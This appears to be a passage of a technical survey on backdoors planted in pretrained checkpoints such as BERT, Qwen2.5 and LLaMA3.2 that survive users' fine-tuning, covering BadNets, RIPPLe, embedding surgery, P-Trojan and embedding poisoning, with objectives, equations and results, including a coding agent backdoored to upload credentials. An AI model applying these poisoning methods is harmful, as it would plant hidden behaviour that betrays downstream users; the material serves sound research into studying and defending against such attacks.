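# Backdoors in pretrained models that survive fine-tuning

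## Pretrained checkpoints, fine-tuning and inherited backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might sort mail correctly but let through any message containing the letters "cf". A system can inherit a backdoor when an attacker tampers with a general-purpose model and publishes it, and someone else downloads the model and trains it further for their own purpose. If the backdoor survives that training, the finished system contains it even though the owner did nothing to create it and it appears nowhere in their data.

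### From checkpoint to finished system

A neural network computes its answers using numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that others can download and train further. People share checkpoints because pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, costs far more than the later stages. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is the standard example in the early research on inherited backdoors. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mostly by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and training the network to predict them, which needs no human labels.

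BERT is an encoder, a model that turns an input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. To classify a text, the user takes the vector for a special marker at the start of the input. This vector, called the output representation, has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The user then adds a classifier, a matrix with one row of 768 weights per label, which turns the vector into a score for each label. For a task with two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, the classifier has 1,536 weights, and the other 110 million come from the checkpoint. The user trains the checkpoint and classifier together on labelled examples of the downstream task, the job the system is for. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for any of their results.

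Image models work the same way. An attacker who controls the checkpoint therefore controls nearly all of the weights that fine-tuning starts from. The classifier receives only the model's output representation, so if a bad review containing the trigger produces the same vector as a good one, the classifier cannot distinguish them.

### What the user trains, and on what signal

In full fine-tuning, the user updates every weight. At the opposite extreme, the user freezes the encoder and trains only a new classifier, so the checkpoint's weights stay exactly as downloaded. This works better with some encoders than others. Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's start-marker vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

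Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) lies between the two. The user trains a small set of weights, either added to the model or selected from it, and leaves the rest alone. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that keeps the downloaded weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, a setting used in the paper, $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. In prompt tuning, the user trains only a few extra input vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) did this with an 11-billion-weight model, leaving its weights unchanged and training as few as 20,480 numbers per task.

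Fine-tuning methods also differ in the signal that drives the training. In supervised fine-tuning, the user supplies example answers and the model learns to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update and reinforcement learning as tuning at the level of the response. The score can come from a model of human preferences or, in newer practice, from a check on whether the answer is right. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI combined the two signals, fine-tuning GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning from people's rankings of its outputs. Either signal can be used with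 full fine-tuning or a LoRA, so "the user fine-tuned the model" can describe very different amounts of change to the weights an attacker tampered with.

### BadNets

Backdoor research on deep networks starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In this attack, the attacker copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, changes their labels to the desired outputs, and trains the network as usual. On handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner. One version trained the network to read each triggered digit as the next one up, which it did on more than 99% of triggered images. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, so a user who tested it on clean images would find nothing wrong.

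Gu and colleagues then trained a detector on 8,612 images of U.S. road signs. It classified stop signs as speed limit signs 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the sticker, when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. The researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

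In these experiments the attacker supplies the final model. In a third experiment, which the later work in this section builds on, the user modifies the model first. The user downloads the backdoored U.S. sign model, keeps its early (convolutional) layers, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The attacker aims to cause errors of any kind. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the drop came from the backdoor. Gu and colleagues could enlarge the drop by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. With a factor of 100, accuracy on clean signs fell to 59.4%, which a user might well notice.

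This was an easy test of survival because the neurons that detected the sticker were in layers the user did not retrain, so the Swedish training could not remove them. The experiment does not show what happens when the user updates every weight.

### The attacker's objective

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, took up that harder case for BERT and wrote down what the attacker wants. Weight poisoning means planting a backdoor by changing a checkpoint's weights before release. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights the attacker releases and $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ for the weights that result once the user has fine-tuned them. Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The attacker looks for

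$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

while keeping the user's own loss $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ about where an honest checkpoint $\theta_0$ would have left it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FT}\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta_P)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}_{FT}\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta_0)\big).$$

The BadNets attacker who delivers a finished model can minimise $\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)$ directly. An attacker who releases a pretrained checkpoint neither controls nor observes the fine-tuning that produces the final weights. If the attacker ignores this step, clean training can overwrite the backdoor. The poisoning can also damage what the model learned in pretraining, and then the user gets a poor classifier and looks for another checkpoint. The choice of trigger can help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on ordinary text, and fine-tuning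 would soon overwrite the association. A rare string such as "cf" or "tq" will hardly occur in the user's data, so clean training does little to directly change the model's response to it.

An attacker does not need much ingenuity to get people to use a backdoored checkpoint. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attacker could pose as a mirror for a well-known model or advertise weights specialised for a particular field.

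### How much the attacker knows

An attacker who wants to minimise a loss after the user's fine-tuning has to guess how the user will fine-tune. Kurita and colleagues consider two cases, and in both they assume the attacker does not know settings such as the learning rate. In the first, the attacker has the user's fine-tuning dataset, which is realistic when the user trains on a public benchmark. In the second, the attacker has only proxy data, meaning a dataset for a similar task from another source.

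How much a proxy dataset weakens an attack is hard to predict, and similarity of subject seems to be a poor guide. Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT with the plain BadNets method and then fine-tuned it on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs when the attacker had used SST-2 itself, and also when the attacker had used Yelp or Amazon reviews as a proxy. With IMDb reviews, which are also about films, it succeeded on 14.5%.

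An attacker may need very little proxy data. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly rewrites a few layers of a large language model, instead of training it in the ordinary way, so that the trigger leads to the attacker's output. This takes 15 examples of the target task, which an attacker could take from a public dataset or have a chatbot write.

The least-informed attacker does not know the user's task, and a backdoor built under that condition is task-agnostic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attack image encoders this way in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, using unlabelled pictures and ten reference images of a target class from the internet. The attacker still has to guess which classes the task will include, because a backdoor aimed at "sunflower" produces that answer only if the user's task has a sunflower class.

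A claim that the attacker knows nothing about the user's fine-tuning needs checking against the experiments. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with no access to the user's later training. In their main tests, though, the attacker poisons SST-2 and the user first fine-tunes on clean SST-2, so the attacker already has the data for that round. They regard this as the worst case for the attacker, because clean examples of the poisoned task should be the most effective at removing the backdoor.

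### Measuring an inherited backdoor

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, excluding those already in the target class, that produce the attacker's chosen output. For example, if an attacker wants every review called positive, and the model labels 950 of 1,000 negative reviews positive once the trigger is inserted, the ASR is 95%. Kurita and colleagues call this the label flip rate, and *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, also excludes inputs already in the target class. Without this exclusion, a model with no backdoor would score about 50% on a test set where half the reviews were positive, just by labelling those reviews correctly.

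A model without a backdoor still has a nonzero label flip rate because it makes ordinary errors. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned a clean BERT on SST-2 and found that it mislabeled 4.2% of triggered negative reviews. This baseline varies with the task and the training settings. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, it was 6.3% on SST-2 and 13.9% on toxic post detection. The backdoor therefore accounts for at most about ten points of the 14.5% label flip rate that the IMDb-based attack achieved.

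With subtler triggers, a clean model's errors can account for most of the measured attack success rate (ASR). Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing*, ran triggered test sets through BERT models that had never seen poisoned data. On SST-2, the ASR was 8.9% for inserted trigger words, 25.5% for a particular sentence structure, and 79.5% for rewriting the whole text in the style of poetry. On a hate-speech dataset, the poetry trigger scored 88.6% on the clean model and 90.0% on the backdoored one, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, and others had changed meaning, so that the "wrong" label was correct. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two models' success rates. For inherited backdoors, the natural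 comparison is a clean checkpoint that has gone through the same fine-tuning.

Clean accuracy, meaning performance on inputs without a trigger, needs the same comparison. In Kurita and colleagues' tests, clean BERT reached 92.9% on SST-2. The checkpoint poisoned with IMDb data reached 83.1%, a gap that should make a user suspicious, but the one poisoned with Yelp data reached 90.8%, which most users would accept. However, a score on one task is a poor measure of a general-purpose model. When Li and colleagues used the BadNets method to poison GPT2-XL, an older language model, with the full SST-2 training set, its score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by 29%.

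Cui and colleagues compute a backdoor's persistence as its attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning divided by its ASR at release, so a backdoor that falls from 80% to 60% has a persistence of 75%. The ratio doesn't show how well the backdoor worked at release. When they applied BadEdit to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, the ASR was 53% at release, 54% after a round of fine-tuning on clean SST-2, and 52% after a second round that added mathematics and programming, with some SST-2 data mixed in. Persistence was therefore 98%, even though the backdoor failed on nearly half its inputs at release. Li and colleagues had reported success rates of up to 100% for BadEdit.

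Even the 53% may not measure a backdoor. Cui and colleagues describe ASR as a share of all triggered inputs and give no figure for a clean model. If BadEdit's target output was one of the two sentiment labels, as its original design suggests, a model that ignored the trigger would score near 50% on an evenly split test set. Fine-tuning would barely change that score, so the backdoor would appear to persist. Other attacks in the same experiments are easier to interpret. For example, plain BadNets poisoning had an ASR of 46% at release on this model and 0% after the first round.

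The ratio also misranks attacks. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ASR of a poisoning attack with an optimised trigger fell from 100% to 91% after the first round, a persistence of 91%. On another small model, LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit's ASR went from 49% to 53%, and Cui and colleagues list its persistence as 100%. The attack with the lower persistence is the more dangerous one. For a dormant backdoor, which has no effect until the user fine-tunes the model, the ratio is meaningless because its denominator is near zero. The only useful measure in that case is the ASR after fine-tuning, compared with a clean model's.

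## Training a backdoor so that later clean training does not erase it

### What one clean step does to a backdoor

At each step of fine-tuning, the user computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of clean examples. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the user moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the step. These steps also change the backdoor's loss, which the user never computes, because triggered inputs pass through the same weights.

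Kurita and colleagues worked out by how much. Over a small move $d$, a smooth loss changes by about $\nabla\mathcal{L}^\top d$, its gradient multiplied by the move. A clean step is the move $d = -\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$, so the backdoor's loss changes by

$$\mathcal{L}_P\big(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big) - \mathcal{L}_P(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta) + O(\eta^2).$$

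The last term stands for everything that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The main term is the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A step on clean data also lowers the backdoor's loss if the inner product is positive, but raises that loss and weakens the backdoor if it is negative. Gradient alignment is the degree to which the two gradients agree in this sense.

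Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of the backdoor loss is $(3,-1)$, and the gradient of the clean loss is $(-2,1)$. Their inner product is $3\times(-2) + (-1)\times 1 = -7$, so one clean step with learning rate $\eta = 0.01$ raises the backdoor loss by about 0.07. If the clean gradient were $(2,1)$, the inner product would be 5 and the step would lower the backdoor loss by about 0.05. If it were $(1,3)$, the inner product would be zero and the step would not change the backdoor loss to first order.

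A rise of 0.07 is small, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the attacker's output, so a backdoor that works with 99% probability has a loss of 0.01. Ten steps that each add 0.07 would raise the loss to 0.71 and lower the probability to 49%, so a classifier with two labels would go back to the right answer. A backdoor with a lower loss at release can survive more of these steps.

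The inner product also explains why rare triggers such as "cf" last. The clean gradient is close to zero at the weights that store the trigger's vector, so those weights add almost nothing to the inner product.

The idea came from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference between two training examples by the inner product of their gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) also compares gradients, and protects old tasks by removing from each update the part that opposes their stored gradients. An attacker cannot control the user's updates, but can choose the starting weights or the trigger.

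Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested the account on language models that write and run code. They planted a backdoor by ordinary training and measured the alignment between the clean gradient and the backdoor's gradient. Alignment was negative in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from each. They then built variants of one backdoored model that differed in the backdoor's strength, measured by its initial loss, or in its alignment with the clean gradient. When alignment was roughly constant, the ASR after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. When strength was roughly constant, ASR generally rose with alignment, though not at every point. They measured alignment on the same data they used for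 fine-tuning, which a real attacker would seldom have.

The formula describes one step from one point, and both gradients turn as the weights move. It also leaves out curvature, which matters most for a well-trained backdoor. Once the attacker has trained the backdoor's loss to its minimum, its gradient is close to zero there, and so is the inner product, whatever the clean data. On the first-order account such a backdoor should hardly fade. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) treats the equivalent case for ordinary tasks. If a model has finished learning one task and training on another moves its weights by $\Delta w$, the first task's loss rises by about

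$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss and $\kappa$ is its largest curvature in any direction. With $\kappa = 4$ and a move of length 0.5, the loss rises by at most 0.5. Forgetting therefore also depends on how far the user's training travels and on how flat the loss is around the released weights, neither of which appears in the inner product.

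### RIPPLe: changing the weights to avoid the conflict

Written in full, the attacker's objective from the previous section is one minimisation inside another:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_P\big(\arg\min \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big).$$

In the outer problem the attacker chooses $\theta$, and in the inner problem the user fine-tunes the model starting from $\theta$. Ordinary gradient descent cannot solve this bilevel problem directly, since every trial value of $\theta$ would require a complete fine-tuning run. Plain BadNets poisoning minimises only $\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)$, without accounting for the user's fine-tuning.

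Kurita and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its first step. Their method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\!\big(0,\; -\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big).$$

The second part is a penalty on negative inner products, weighted by $\lambda$. In the two-weight example, the inner product of $-7$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ adds 0.7 to the loss. An inner product of 5 or 50 adds nothing. RIPPLe therefore penalizes weights where clean training would damage the backdoor, but it does not reward weights where clean training would reinforce it.

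Minimising the penalty exactly requires second derivatives, because the penalty contains gradients. Kurita and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that they could treat the clean gradient as a fixed vector and ignore second-order effects without weakening the attack, so they did this throughout. For cases where the attacker lacks the user's data, they computed the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ on proxy data, such as IMDb reviews in place of SST-2. The approximation only has to get the sign of the inner product right, which may be why a rough proxy can work.

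### Embedding surgery: moving the trigger before training

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it starts processing a text by looking up these vectors. Kurita and colleagues' second technique, embedding surgery, gives the trigger a better starting vector in three steps.

1. Find ten words that go with the target class. A simple classifier trained on word counts gives each word a weight, and the score favours common words, since these are more likely to carry the same meaning in another dataset. For IMDb the list included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful".
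2. Average the vectors of these words, taken from a model that the attacker has fine-tuned on clean data (proxy data, if the attacker has nothing better).
3. Write the average over the trigger's own vector.

The attacker then runs RIPPLe from this starting point, a combination called RIPPLES. After the surgery, the network processes "cf" much as it processes "great". The user's sentiment training barely changes the vector for "cf", and it reinforces the link between words like "great" and positive sentiment, which the backdoor relies on.

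The quality of the word list depends on the data. For spam detection with Lingspam, a collection built around a linguistics mailing list, the ten-item list included "language", "the", "linguistics" and several punctuation marks.

### Results on BERT

In 2020, Kurita and colleagues tested their attack on BERT with full fine-tuning. They attacked sentiment classification on SST-2, toxicity detection on OffensEval and spam detection on the Enron emails. The target class was always the one an attacker would want, namely positive, non-toxic or not spam. The triggers were five rare strings, including "cf" and "tq". They inserted one trigger into each altered film sentence (about 11 words on average), three into each post and thirty into each email. In an email of about 328 words, that is one trigger for every eleven words, which a human reader would notice. Half of the attacker's training examples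 contained triggers.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, after the user's fine-tuning at the default settings. "Same data" means the attacker had the user's training set.

| Task and attacker's data | No backdoor | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, same data | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | 4.2 | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Sentiment, Yelp or Amazon | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
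| Toxicity, same data | 7.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw | 7.3 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 |
| Toxicity, Twitter | 7.3 | 79.5 | 87.1 | 100 |
| Spam, same data | 0.4 | 97.1 | 0.4 | 57.8 |
| Spam, Lingspam | 0.4 | 97.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |

People usually quote the jump from 14.5% to 99.8% with IMDb as the proxy, where RIPPLe also raised the damaged clean accuracy from 83.1% to 92.7%. This case is unusually favourable. Kurita and colleagues tuned RIPPLe's settings on IMDb, and they list 5,000 training steps for RIPPLe against 1,250 for plain poisoning, which they had limited because longer training hurt its clean accuracy. When they repeated the experiment on XLNet, another language model, plain poisoning reached 94.9% with IMDb but failed with Yelp, at 50.5%, where RIPPLe reached 97.2%. The penalty seems to make the attack less sensitive to a bad match between proxy and model, which helps an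 attacker who cannot tell in advance which proxies will fail.

On toxicity RIPPLe alone added six to eight points to plain poisoning with proxy data, and the surgery supplied most of the rest.

Spam detection was much harder to backdoor. Plain poisoning reached 97%, but the clean score, measured as macro F1 (which averages a score for each class), dropped from 99.0 to 41.0. A filter that let nearly every message through would do about as badly, so the 97% hardly measures a backdoor. RIPPLe with the user's own data kept the clean score at 98.8 but planted no backdoor. Kurita and colleagues had to cut $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.00001 on this task because the stronger penalty stopped the model from learning the backdoor. RIPPLES reached 57.8% with the same clean score. With Lingspam it reached 60.5%, but the clean score was 68.8, and few users would deploy that filter. Kurita and colleagues suspect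 that the signs of spam, such as get-rich-quick schemes and drugs, are too strong for a few odd strings to outweigh.

### Why the two parts work better together

Almost every method reaches a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on sentiment at the default settings, so Kurita and colleagues compared the parts of RIPPLES under harsher fine-tuning, where a clean model's ASR is 6.3%. With IMDb as the proxy, ASR was 30.1% for embedding surgery without any poisoning, 29.6% for RIPPLe without surgery, and 52.8% for the two together. With the user's own data, the rates were 38.6%, 50.5% and 63.1%, in the same order.

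The order also matters. Surgery after RIPPLe reached only 25.7% with IMDb, less than surgery alone, probably because RIPPLe trains the rest of the network to respond to the trigger's vector and surgery then replaces that vector. When surgery comes first, it places the trigger near the target class, so RIPPLe needs to change less in the layers above.

These tests support the inner-product penalty less than the headline results do. With Yelp and Amazon as proxies, RIPPLe alone reached 14.3% and 10.3%, below plain poisoning at 25.5% and 14.7%. Plain poisoning with surgery reached 57.2% on Amazon data, slightly more than the 55.8% of the full method, RIPPLES. On the other three data sources, RIPPLES beat that combination by 12 to 24 points. Judging from these numbers, the penalty alone does not reliably protect the backdoor, and much of the lasting effect comes from where the surgery puts the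 trigger.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) takes the same idea further with an attack on CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. The attack pulls the output representations of all triggered images together and moves them close to the centre of the target class. An accompanying theorem shows that the clean and backdoor gradients do not oppose each other if clean pictures and captions match by a wide enough margin compared with the remaining distance to that centre. Making triggered pictures resemble ordinary members of the class therefore aligns the gradients without the attacker having to penalise inner products one by one. The theorem holds only locally, and a long fine-tuning run can leave the region where it applies.

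### P-Trojan: choosing the trigger to fit the clean gradient

In RIPPLe the attacker settles on a trigger and searches for weights. P-Trojan, which Cui and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, begins with a search for the trigger. The attacker takes a clean model and a dataset for the target task, adds a short string of tokens $\tau$ to the end of each prompt, and looks for the string that makes the two gradients most alike:

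$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau\ \frac{G_b^\top G_c}{\lVert G_b\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert}.$$

$G_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean examples, and $G_b$ is the gradient on triggered examples with the attacker's output. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and $-1$ when opposed. Both gradients are taken with respect to the vectors that the model's last layer produces for each token, so they are far smaller than gradients over all the weights. Cui and colleagues search by swapping tokens in and out, a method other researchers developed to find strings that jailbreak chatbots. The attacker then plants the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on clean and triggered examples together.

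The triggers were 3 to 15 tokens long. Their length alone makes them harder to find than "cf", which a defender can find by testing each word in the vocabulary.

### The bound and what it assumes

Cui and colleagues argue for the method with two bounds. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity. The first bound limits the gap between the two losses:

$$\lvert\mathcal{L}_b - \mathcal{L}_c\rvert \le \beta D\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

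Here $\beta$ limits how steep the losses can be and $D$ is the diameter of the region in which the last-layer vectors lie. Raising $c$ from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the square root from 1.26 to 0.89, so the permitted gap shrinks by 29%. The second bound covers fine-tuning. If the user's training moves the weights by a distance of at most $\Delta$ and does not raise the clean loss on the target task, then

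$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\delta\theta) \le \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - v\,\Delta\,G\,c,$$

where $G$ limits the length of the gradients and $v$ is a positive constant that links the last-layer vectors to the weights. The final term is the first-order benefit of alignment. The middle term is a cost that grows with the square of the distance moved. The bound rules out a rise in the backdoor's loss only while $\Delta \le 2vGc/\beta$. A similarity of 0.60 thus covers moves three times as long as a similarity of 0.20 does, and beyond that distance the loss may rise. Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients the user's training cannot weaken the backdoor, but this too holds only for short moves.

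The proofs also need more than the stated assumptions. They give a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments. The first bound depends only on the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are parallel but one is ten times as long as the other, the bound gives a gap of zero between the losses, although the losses change at very different rates. The proof of the second bound treats all of the user's fine-tuning as a single move along the clean gradient. It also assumes that a change in the weights affects the last-layer vectors of clean and triggered prompts in the same way, even though these are different inputs. Finally, the attacker aligns the gradients on the clean model, before poisoning changes the weights that the user will receive.

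### Results on Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3.2

Cui and colleagues tested three small open language models. They trained each one to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger appeared, using 2,000 triggered examples, which made up 40% of the poisoned training set. A clean model would almost never give this reply to a film review, so a high attack success rate is stronger evidence of a backdoor here than in a two-label task. They then fine-tuned each model as a user would, first on clean SST-2 data (the clean-up round) and then on mathematics problems from GSM8K and programming tasks from MBPP (the cross-task round).

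They compared P-Trojan with a fixed trigger of rare tokens and with a trigger of the same length optimised instead for the lowest backdoor loss. The second comparison is the most informative part of the design because it separates the effect of alignment from the effect of optimising the trigger at all. The entries give ASR in per cent at release, after the clean-up round and after the cross-task round.

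| Trigger | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rare tokens | 100, 70, 10 | 46, 0, 0 | 87, 4, 2 |
| Optimised for low loss | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 4, 17 | 100, 77, 29 |
| P-Trojan | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

P-Trojan's persistence was 99% to 100% in every case. The trigger optimised for low loss worked just as well at release but then faded, almost completely on the 1.5-billion-weight model. Within these experiments, alignment accounts for the difference in persistence.

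Cui and colleagues report the cosine similarity for two triggers as direct evidence for the mechanism. It was 0.20 for the fixed trigger, whose ASR fell from 100% to 70% during training on clean SST-2 data, and 0.60 for P-Trojan's, whose ASR stayed at 100%. Two points cannot establish a trend, and the lower one does not fit the first-order account, under which a positive similarity means clean training should have strengthened the backdoor slightly. Either the gradients changed direction during training or similarity at the last layer is a poor guide to similarity over the weights. Zhan and colleagues measured similarity using gradients over the weights and found negative values for plain backdoors, which fit the account better.

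### How far the claim reaches

The user in these experiments trains on the attacker's task. This seems closer to the best case for a trigger optimised to align with that task's gradient, though Cui and colleagues regard it as the worst case for the attacker. They also mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 examples into the cross-task round for the two larger models. When they left these out, the ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. The ASR stayed at 100% when the user moved to SST-5, a version of the same reviews with five labels, and when the attacker poisoned GSM8K instead of SST-2, which made GSM8K the target task. None of these runs tests the case where the attacker guesses the user's task wrongly and the user never returns to the attacker's task.

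The attack also noticeably hurt one model's performance. After both rounds of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B with P-Trojan solved 41% of the GSM8K problems, while a clean model with the same training solved 59%.

The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to a coding agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model, where a backdoor made the agent upload a file of credentials. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 52%, against 40% for a plain backdoor with an ordinary trigger. That is a gain of twelve cases in a test of a hundred, and some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's. Their own method, PersistBD, which retrains the weights with the trigger fixed, reached 80%, and the two methods together reached 100%. Choosing a trigger evidently helps, but it was not enough alone on the larger model.

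A backdoor that survives fine-tuning can still leave traces. Cui and colleagues ran a detector called *BadActs* (2024) on their poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B. It learns each neuron's normal range of activity from clean data, then scores each new input by how far its activity falls outside those ranges. It flagged 99% of the triggered inputs and 10% of the clean ones. Cui and colleagues take the false alarms as a sign that the detector has limited practical use, and they are right if it is used to block inputs outright. If ten inputs in 10,000 carry the trigger, it would block about 1,000 clean inputs along with those ten. But it could instead select inputs for a second check, which would then have to examine only about a tenth of them, while missing about 1% of the triggered ones. The optimisation that aligned the gradients evidently did not make the model's neuron activity look normal on triggered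 inputs.

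## Backdoors stored in word embeddings and lower layers

RIPPLe and P-Trojan are both designed to keep the user's training steps from damaging the backdoor. An attacker can also put the backdoor in weights that those steps barely change. In BERT, these are the embedding of any word that never occurs in the user's data and the weights of the lower layers.

### Why an absent word's vector hardly moves

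BERT keeps its embeddings in a table with one row of 768 numbers per token. The loss on a sentence does not depend on the rows of tokens that are not in it, so their gradient is exactly zero. If "cf" never occurs in the user's training data, the clean loss never changes its row.

One pull remains. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing large, and it acts on a row whether or not the batch uses it. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies the row by $1-\eta\lambda$. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, so three passes through it in batches of 32 take about 6,300 steps. With $\eta = 2\times10^{-5}$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the row ends up at

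$$(1 - 2\times10^{-7})^{6300} \approx 0.9987$$

of its original length. It has lost about 0.13%, and its direction is the same as before because decay scales all 768 numbers by the same factor. Most users also lower the learning rate towards zero during training, which roughly halves the loss.

This arithmetic applies to optimisers like AdamW, which apply weight decay separately from the gradient. Some older code instead adds the decay to the gradient before Adam divides it by its typical size. Even a tiny decay term then moves each number by about one learning rate per step, or 0.126 over the run. The numbers in BERT's embedding table are mostly around 0.05, so this would wipe out the planted vector.

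A backdoor may stop working even if its trigger's embedding vector stays the same, because fine-tuning changes the layers above it. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, clean fine-tuning on SST-2 reduced the success rate of a plain backdoor with a rare-token trigger from 100% to 70%.

### Embedding poisoning

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, planted a backdoor by changing only the trigger word's row in the embedding table. In this attack, called embedding poisoning, the attacker trains that row. Embedding surgery instead replaces the row with an average of existing words' vectors, and RIPPLe then trains the whole model.

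The attacker starts from a BERT classifier that already does the task and picks a rare word such as "cf". At each step, the attacker inserts the trigger at random places in a batch of 32 texts and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the target label. The gradient is taken only with respect to the trigger's row $e$, whose original value is $e_0$. The attacker moves the row and then rescales it to its original length:

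$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\nabla_e\mathcal{L}, \qquad e \leftarrow e\,\frac{\lVert e_0\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.05, which is 2,500 times the rate in the decay example. Suppose a step changes a row of length 1, $(0.6, 0.8)$, to $(-1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2. Rescaling the row to length 1 gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which points in a different direction from the original. A defender who looks for rows of unusual length will miss this change. Comparing the table with Google's original BERT should work better, since benign fine-tuning barely changes the rows of rare words.

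The attack changes one row of the embedding matrix, which holds 768 of the model's 110 million weights. A text without the trigger never uses that row, so the model's output on it does not change. On SST-2, clean accuracy was 92.6% before and after the attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. Plain BadNets poisoning also reached 100% but lowered clean accuracy to 91.5%, or to 88.3% when the attacker had only Amazon reviews. An attacker can plant several backdoors this way, one per row. On the five-label version of SST-2, Yang and colleagues gave each label its own trigger word, and all five worked nearly every time.

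### Attacking without any data

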